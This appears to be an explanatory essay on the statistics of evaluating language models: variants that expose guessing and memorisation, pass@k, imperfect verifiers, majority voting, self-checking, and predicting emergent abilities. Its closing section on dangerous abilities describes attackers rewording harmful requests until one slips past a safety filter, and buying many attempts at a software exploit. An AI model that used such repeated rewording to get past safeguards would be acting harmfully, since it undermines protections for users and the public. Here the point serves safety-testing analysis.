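A new name or wording can expose a model that has memorised the exact text, but it does little to identify a guesser. Changing the number is more informative because the old answer is now wrong. If 847 keeps appearing, the model may be remembering the original or may favour 847 when it can't solve a puzzle. The earlier check with unrelated puzzles can separate the two, because only a favourite guess should turn up there too.

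Several variants are better than one because each gives another chance to see a change. In the locker puzzle, replacing 11 with 13, 17, 31, 37, 41, 47, 61, 71, 101 or 131 gives ten variants, each with a different answer among the same 13 candidates. A tester can make four attempts at each, for a total of 40. If the variants are no harder than the original, a model that solves the puzzle 7.5% of the time should get about three right. It would fail all four attempts at any one variant 73% of the time, so only the total is very informative. Failing all 40 would be fairly strong evidence against a 7.5% solving rate, because a model with that rate would do so only 4.4% of the time.

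#### Three hits on one answer or on three

Three successes on three variants are much harder to explain by luck than three successes on one puzzle. On puzzles with answers from 0 to 999, the guesser from an earlier example gives each of its ten favourite numbers 5% of the time and each other number about 0.05% of the time. The tester doesn't know which numbers are the favourites.

Suppose all 40 attempts are on one puzzle, whose answer is equally likely to be any number. There is a 1% chance that the answer is one of the guesser's favourites, and if it is, the guesser gets three or more right 32% of the time. Luck therefore produces three or more correct answers in about 1 case in 310. If the 40 attempts are instead spread over ten variants with different answers, also picked at random, a single favourite can no longer account for correct answers on three different variants. Luck produces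 that result in only about 1 case in 150,000.

The calculation depends on the answers being hard to guess, and a tester can arrange that by writing variants of the problems. Luong and colleagues took a problem that asked for a list of 2,025 numbers and asked for their sum instead, which is 4,151,879,777. Such rewriting doesn't always work. They also turned a yes/no question into one asking for the smallest suitable number, which is 3 and still easy to guess.

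#### A guesser that does part of the work

Correct answers spread across different variants could still come from a model that uses the easy clues and then guesses. All ten locker answers are among the 13 candidates it would guess from, so it would also get about three right in 40, on different variants.

Wrong answers can reveal this kind of guessing, because each variant serves as a control for the other nine. The tester counts every reply that is correct for any of the ten variants, even if the model gave it to a different one. If the model ignores the changed number, each of those replies has a one in ten chance of matching the variant it was given to. A model that picks evenly from the 13 candidates would give about 31 such replies, and about three would match by chance. If a model gives only five such replies and three match, guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. This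 check complements the control puzzles described earlier, which remove the key clue instead of changing it.

### Alice and her brothers

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models a question of this form: Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used four nearly identical versions with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times for every model and type of prompt.

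Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and some never were. GPT-4o, the best, averaged 65%. The older GPT-4 varied most strikingly between versions of the puzzle. In 60 attempts at each, it was nearly always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, but nearly always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. A tester who tried only one of these versions would have concluded either that GPT-4 could solve the puzzle or that it couldn't.

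The researchers also asked easier questions about similar families, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer, and most of the models got it right nearly every time. So the models could read the question, add one and count Alice as a girl, but often failed to combine these steps. The numbers may not fully explain the swings, because the versions also differ in whether brothers or sisters come first.

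When the researchers read the rare correct answers from weak models, they often found entirely wrong reasoning that happened to produce the right number. They put the guess rate at about 10%, since any model that can process the question would tend to guess a small number. At that rate, 30 attempts give three correct answers by chance, on average. In the better models, most correct answers came with correct reasoning, so the researchers concluded that these models could reason but did so unreliably. All of the models are now long out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to read too much into success or failure on one variant.

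### Benchmarks that change the numbers

Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to hundreds of problems. Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote 230 short programs, each of which takes an existing problem, fills in new numbers and calculates the new answer. They made five variants of each problem, or 1,150 in all. Half of the problems came from the MATH collection, with these results:

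| Model | Original problems | Variants | Original right, at most one of five variants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 46.4% | 16.5% |

The last column is meant to catch problems that a model gets right without understanding them. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 originals, but on seven of them it failed at least four of the five variants. Those seven account for at least 28 of its 43 wrong answers on the variants. We would expect errors to be concentrated like this if the model remembered a few answers and solved the rest. But o3-mini and GPT-4o also have seven such problems each. Perhaps the same few variants are unusually hard, or are scored incorrectly because answers had to match the expected text exactly.

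For weak models, the last column also reflects ordinary unreliability. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time, whatever numbers the problem uses, will solve the original and at most one of the five variants 13% of the time without recalling any answers, which is close to Llama's figure.

Luong and colleagues found smaller drops on 400 olympiad problems reworded, given different numbers or padded with irrelevant details. Across five models, scores fell by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points. Scores rose in a few categories. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's combinatorics score went from 15.5% to 17.8%. Perhaps these models had memorised few of the original problems, or recognised them despite the changes.

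### When the variant is harder than the original

A lower score on variants may only mean that the variants are harder. Hong and colleagues adjusted the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty the same, and report that calculation errors didn't rise significantly. But one of their examples shows how hard this is to do. The original problem has a right-angled triangle with short sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26. One variant uses the same method but has messier arithmetic, because its short sides are 16 and 10 and its longest side is √356, or about 18.87.

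The wrong answers again help show why a model fails on a variant. The model should make a variety of mistakes if the variant is simply harder, but if it is relying on memory, it should keep giving the original answer where it no longer fits. A tester can also include variants that are clearly easier than the original. A model that can solve the problem should do better on those, while one that only remembers the old answer will still fail.

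It also helps to give both versions to someone who hasn't seen the original, or to a model whose training ended before it was published. If the two are equally hard for them, extra difficulty can't easily explain why another model scores lower on the changed version.

### Other tests for recall

The simplest test for recall is to turn off web search and give the chatbot a new puzzle of the same kind, one the tester wrote and never posted. Luong and colleagues found that some models did much worse on new proof problems than on published ones. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO but 11.1% on 18 new problems, and o3 scored 52.4% and 15.1% on the same two sets. Luong and colleagues suggest that such models may have been overfitted, meaning tuned too closely to known problems.

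The evidence is weaker than the scores make it look. Grok got zero on three of the new problems because the service failed to respond. The same o3 model averaged only 22% on the same six USAMO problems in Petrov and colleagues' test, so six problems are too few for a reliable comparison. The new problems may also have been harder. Google's Gemini Deep Think did nearly as well on them as on the USAMO problems (61.1% against 69.0%), but Google wrote the benchmark and used it while developing that model.

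Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice test shows whether a model has memorised the letter of the correct answer. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (Radha and Goktas, 2025) uses this method to split GPT-4o-mini's answers to science questions into reasoning, memorisation and guessing. In its made-up example, a model is right 80% of the time when the answer is in its usual place and 30% to 40% of the time elsewhere. The test misses a model that has memorised the text of the answer, because it will find that text under any letter.

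If a puzzle may have been in the training data, a tester can also give the model the first half of the text and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest word for word, the puzzle was almost certainly in its training data. The model may have memorized the answer even if it doesn't reproduce the text.

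## What a rare success is worth in use

Suppose a tester has ruled out guessing and recall, and the chatbot solves the puzzle in 7.5% of attempts. How useful that is depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A user who can will only waste time and money on the wrong ones. Otherwise, after 40 attempts, the user has about three right answers and no way to tell which they are.

### What one success costs

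A user with a perfect verifier, which accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, can keep trying until an answer passes. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 13 for p = 7.5%. Half of users would succeed within nine attempts, but a 90% chance of success takes 30 attempts and a 99% chance takes 60. These figures are rough because the 7.5% comes from 3 successes in 40 attempts, which is consistent with success rates from 1.6% to 20.4%, so the average could be anything from 5 attempts to about 60.

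Each attempt also needs checking, so

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / p

If an attempt costs 20 cents and a program checks the answers for free, a success costs about $2.70. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, a success also takes more than two hours of work. Rare successes are therefore most useful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as the honeycomb maze or a proof that a program can verify.

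The formula underestimates the cost of solving hard problems if we use the price of a typical attempt. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models write longer replies to problems they seldom solve, and that wrong replies are longer than right ones. Users usually pay by the token, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate costs more than ten times as much per success.

Users also rarely know p in advance, and an average can mislead them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results on 128 MATH problems that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Switching models helps less than one might hope, since Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same ones.

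### When the check lets wrong answers through

Most checks make mistakes. Let t be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a share tp are right and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a chatbot answers correctly in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are correct. It classifies about 98% of the answers correctly, but nearly all of those are wrong answers that it rejects. If the chatbot were correct in 7.5% of its attempts, about 80% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be correct.

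More attempts don't raise this share, because they add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. The table shows what happens if the user takes the first accepted answer, still with p = 1% and f = 2%:

| Maximum attempts | At least one attempt is correct | User ends up with a right answer | User ends up with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17% |
| 40 | 33% | 24% | 47% |
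| 100 | 63% | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 34% | 66% |

The second column is pass@k, which rises towards 100%. The third column levels off at a third. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 900 wrong answers.

A second check could achieve that if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Two independent checks that each accept 2% of wrong answers would together accept 0.04%, and 96% of the answers that passed both would be correct. But checks tend to make the same mistakes. When Iyengar studied eight language models as judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems got past at least six of them.

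Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the share of approved answers that are correct. Suppose p is 10%, and a judge approves right answers 90% of the time, persuasive wrong answers 70% of the time, and other wrong answers 5% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are persuasive. With one verdict per answer, 27% of approved answers are correct. With a majority of very many verdicts, the judge approves every right answer but also every persuasive wrong one, and the share falls to 25%. Iyengar showed that this happens whenever voting increases wrong approvals by a larger factor than right ones, and found that real judges met this condition on the MATH problems but not on a set of science questions.

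It can help to ask the judge a narrower question. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested two ways of checking solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. In the first, a model voted 16 times on whether the whole solution was valid. In the second, it voted on specific possible errors. The researchers set each method's threshold on a separate set of valid solutions, aiming to reject no more than 5% of them. Some valid solutions had received all 16 votes against them, so the first method could not reject anything and accepted all 58 flawed solutions in the test. The second method caught 45 of the 58 and wrongly rejected two of 50 valid solutions.

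### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Programs that passed the original unit tests were accepted, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether they were correct. One task asked for a program that keeps only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

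Weaker models wrote fewer correct programs, and a larger share of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. If a strong model is right more often on its first attempt than a weak model is when its program passes the tests, the weak model can't catch up by trying again, even with unlimited attempts. Several of the models tested couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. These models are old, but the limit is mathematical, so it applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

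Iyengar reports that verifiers make more false acceptances with more capable models. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but the two findings concern different rates. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which can be higher for a strong model because its mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. Then 31% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

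Stroebl and colleagues also found that an accepted program is less likely to be correct the more attempts it took. Earlier failures don't affect a new attempt, but a task that is still unsolved after several attempts is probably a hard one. They illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. That falls to 58% if the first accepted program comes on the second attempt, and to 42% if it comes on the third.

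So even if attempts are free, it can be better to stop early. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only while an accepted program is more likely to be right than wrong, which in this example means two attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm, the chance of being right has to be above 80%, and the user should stop after one attempt. In the real data for four models, the best number of attempts at that ratio was never more than five. When errors did even more harm, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

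### Why majority voting misses rare answers

A user with no verifier can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even without a majority. A success rate of 7.5% could be enough if the wrong answers were all different. But hard problems often have one tempting mistake, and if it is more common than the right answer, more votes make the result worse. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a single attempt is right 30% of the time. The most common of 101 answers is right only about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 answers it almost never is.

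On the MATH problems, voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers levelled off near 43% accuracy, although the model had produced a right answer to 98% of the problems. Voting therefore hardly helps when a model rarely solves a problem, even if its few solutions are sound.

### Finding one right answer among 200

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had more success by asking the model to check its own answers. They collected 200 solutions from Gemini 1.5 Pro to each of the 15 problems on one of the 2024 AIME exams. The model then checked every solution 50 times, each time rewriting it as a formal proof, looking for errors and judging it right or wrong. The researchers scored each solution by the share of checks that judged it right and chose the one with the highest score. If the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them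 in pairs.

| Method | Problems right, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 |
| Highest self-check score among 200 | 8 |
| At least one right answer among 200 | 11 |

One problem asks how many sets of three non-negative whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy a certain equation. Only one of 200 solutions gave the right answer, 601, while 124 answered 1. Most of these had probably found the obvious set, in which all three numbers are 100, and stopped there. The correct solution scored 98%, the best wrong answer 76%, and the answer of 1 no more than 36%. Voting would have failed however many solutions the model wrote. Across the whole exam, the most common of 10,000 answers was no more accurate than the most common of 50.

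The two methods use the verifier differently, which explains why this result seems to contradict the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found. Unit tests accept or reject each program separately, and all accepted programs count as equally good. Zhao and colleagues compared scores and kept only the best. If they had accepted every solution with a score above 50%, up to 26 solutions to the problem about three numbers would have passed, only one of them correct.

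Picking the highest score is like using a threshold that gets stricter as the number of solutions grows. If p is 1%, and half of right answers but only one in 10,000 wrong answers get a near-perfect score, then about 98% of the answers with such scores are right. This holds even if the same verifier would wrongly accept many more answers at a lower threshold. As Iyengar shows, there is still a ceiling, but it depends on the share of right answers among the top scores. If a persuasive wrong answer gets the highest scores, a larger pool makes it more likely to be picked. Self-checking missed three of the 11 AIME problems for which the pool contained a right answer.

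Zhao and colleagues also found that, among questions with at least one right solution, the model picked a right one more often when it had more solutions to choose from. They suggest that some correct solutions are much clearer than others, and that a large pool is more likely to contain a clear one. Selecting programs with unit tests can't benefit from this, because the tests don't measure how clear a program is.

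Writing and fully checking 200 solutions cost about $650 per question at 2024 prices. Discarding weak solutions early reduced this to about $200, and using a cheaper model for the checks reduced it to $12. The exam had only 15 problems, and the researchers ran the full procedure once.

Asking a model whether an answer is right worked much less well. Zhao and colleagues collected solutions that had been hard to judge, including some that reached the right answer by coincidence despite fatal errors. GPT-4o spotted the problem in those lucky solutions 22% of the time, about as often as random guessing would in their test, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview spotted it 80% of the time. Newer models are probably better at this, but the result is a reason to test a model's judgement on known cases before relying on it.

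### Whether rare successes predict later ability

A success rate too low to be useful today could still help predict what the next model will do. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Researchers had noticed that small models score zero on some tasks and that larger ones suddenly do well. Hu and colleagues suspected that the small models did occasionally succeed, but that the usual tests made too few attempts to detect it.

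Their measure, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers until a set number, r, are correct, and divides r by the number of attempts. They allowed up to about 100,000 attempts per problem and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models. These rates rose steadily with the size of the model, roughly following

success rate ≈ e^(−c / N^α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor.

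Made-up numbers show why this can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one twice its size succeeds once in 2,000. The negative logarithm of the success rate has fallen by about a third, from 11.5 to 7.6. If it falls by the same proportion with each further doubling, the next four models will have success rates of 0.7%, 3.6%, 11% and 24%. A test with 40 attempts per model would probably record no successes for the first three models, and then a rapid rise.

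Hu and colleagues trained a series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would do on HumanEval. The prediction was off by 0.05%. They fitted a separate curve for each problem, because models improve at different rates on easy and hard problems.

The method works only if random guessing would practically never succeed, because a constant guess rate would hide the small improvements. The researchers removed films with names such as "it" from a task about guessing films from emoji, because a model might write those words by accident. They also set r as low as 1 or 2, which makes the estimate too high on average, as happens with users who stop at their first success. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and no limit on attempts, the average estimate would be more than 11 times the true rate with r = 1 and about twice the true rate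 with r = 2.

Some tasks also improved faster than the formula predicts. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work that predicts results from easier, related tasks. That work found that sudden improvements are harder to predict than gradual ones, but not impossible. All the models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues were small and came from the same two training recipes, while a company's next chatbot usually differs from the last in much more than size.

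Evidence from more recent models is less direct. In late 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved one of the 15 AIME problems on its first attempt, but 11 within 200 attempts. By the spring of 2025, reasoning models were matching top human contestants on similar exams at the first attempt. This fits the idea that rare successes come before reliable ones. However, these are scores on whole exams, so they don't show that later models first learned to solve the problems that the older model solved rarely.

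Results on individual problems are more mixed. In Yang's retest, RLVR taught a model to solve one of two equally hard AIME problems most of the time, but the model never solved the other one again. Two problems are too few to show which outcome is more common, but they do show that a rare success doesn't guarantee reliable success after further training. A guesser's three successes in 40 attempts would be even less informative, since they give no evidence about the step that the model can't do.

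### When every attempt has to be right

A program that answers customers or pays invoices without supervision has to be right every time, and one error can spoil a task with many steps. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all k are correct is p^k. A model that is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time. For a 90% chance of getting ten in a row right, it would need to be right about 99% of the time, and for 100 in a row, about 99.9%. At p = 7.5%, two attempts in a row would both be correct about once in 180 pairs.

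*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to easy questions. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

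The main, strict score is the share of families in which a model gets all four questions right on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in total. The researchers also report a lenient score, the share of families in which a model gets each question right at least once in four attempts. They tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and reached 100% on the lenient score, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. The difference between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

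Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives scores for individual models:

| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Lowest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few families, and it was more dependable on most questions than its average suggests. A user who knew which kinds of question caused trouble could avoid many errors. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, most often misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with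 text questions.

The scores don't measure how often chatbots fail at everyday questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing failures that people had posted online and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if a failure would seem absurd to readers and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it favours questions that models get wrong. It also lets in some questions by luck, because even if all five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, there would be a one in three chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts.

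People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. That figure can't be compared with the strict family scores, because someone who averages 90.8% may get some questions right every time and others never.

### Dangerous abilities

For a harmful ability, one success may be all that someone needs. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a piece of software in 1 attempt out of 1,000. By most definitions of ability based on a minimum success rate, it can't do the task. But if attempts cost 50 cents each, an attacker would spend $500 on average to get a working attack, and 3,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one. The attacker can also check each attempt reliably by running it against their own copy of the software.

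A safety test with few attempts would probably miss a rare success. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 96% chance of failing all 40 attempts in a 40-attempt test. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 straight failures to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to show that it is probably below 1 in 100,000. How low the rate needs to be depends on how many attempts all the model's users could make together.

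A safeguard has the opposite problem because it has to work every time. If a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful requests and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

A low success rate offers more protection when attempts are slow, expensive or hard to check. If testing an answer takes weeks of laboratory work, nobody can test 1,000 of them, and a user who can't recognise the right answer is limited in the same way as a programmer with poor unit tests. A low success rate also offers more protection when attempts can be detected. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and, independently, a 1% chance of getting the user's account closed for good. The user then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, although someone who can easily open new accounts, or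 who runs the model on their own computer, can keep trying.
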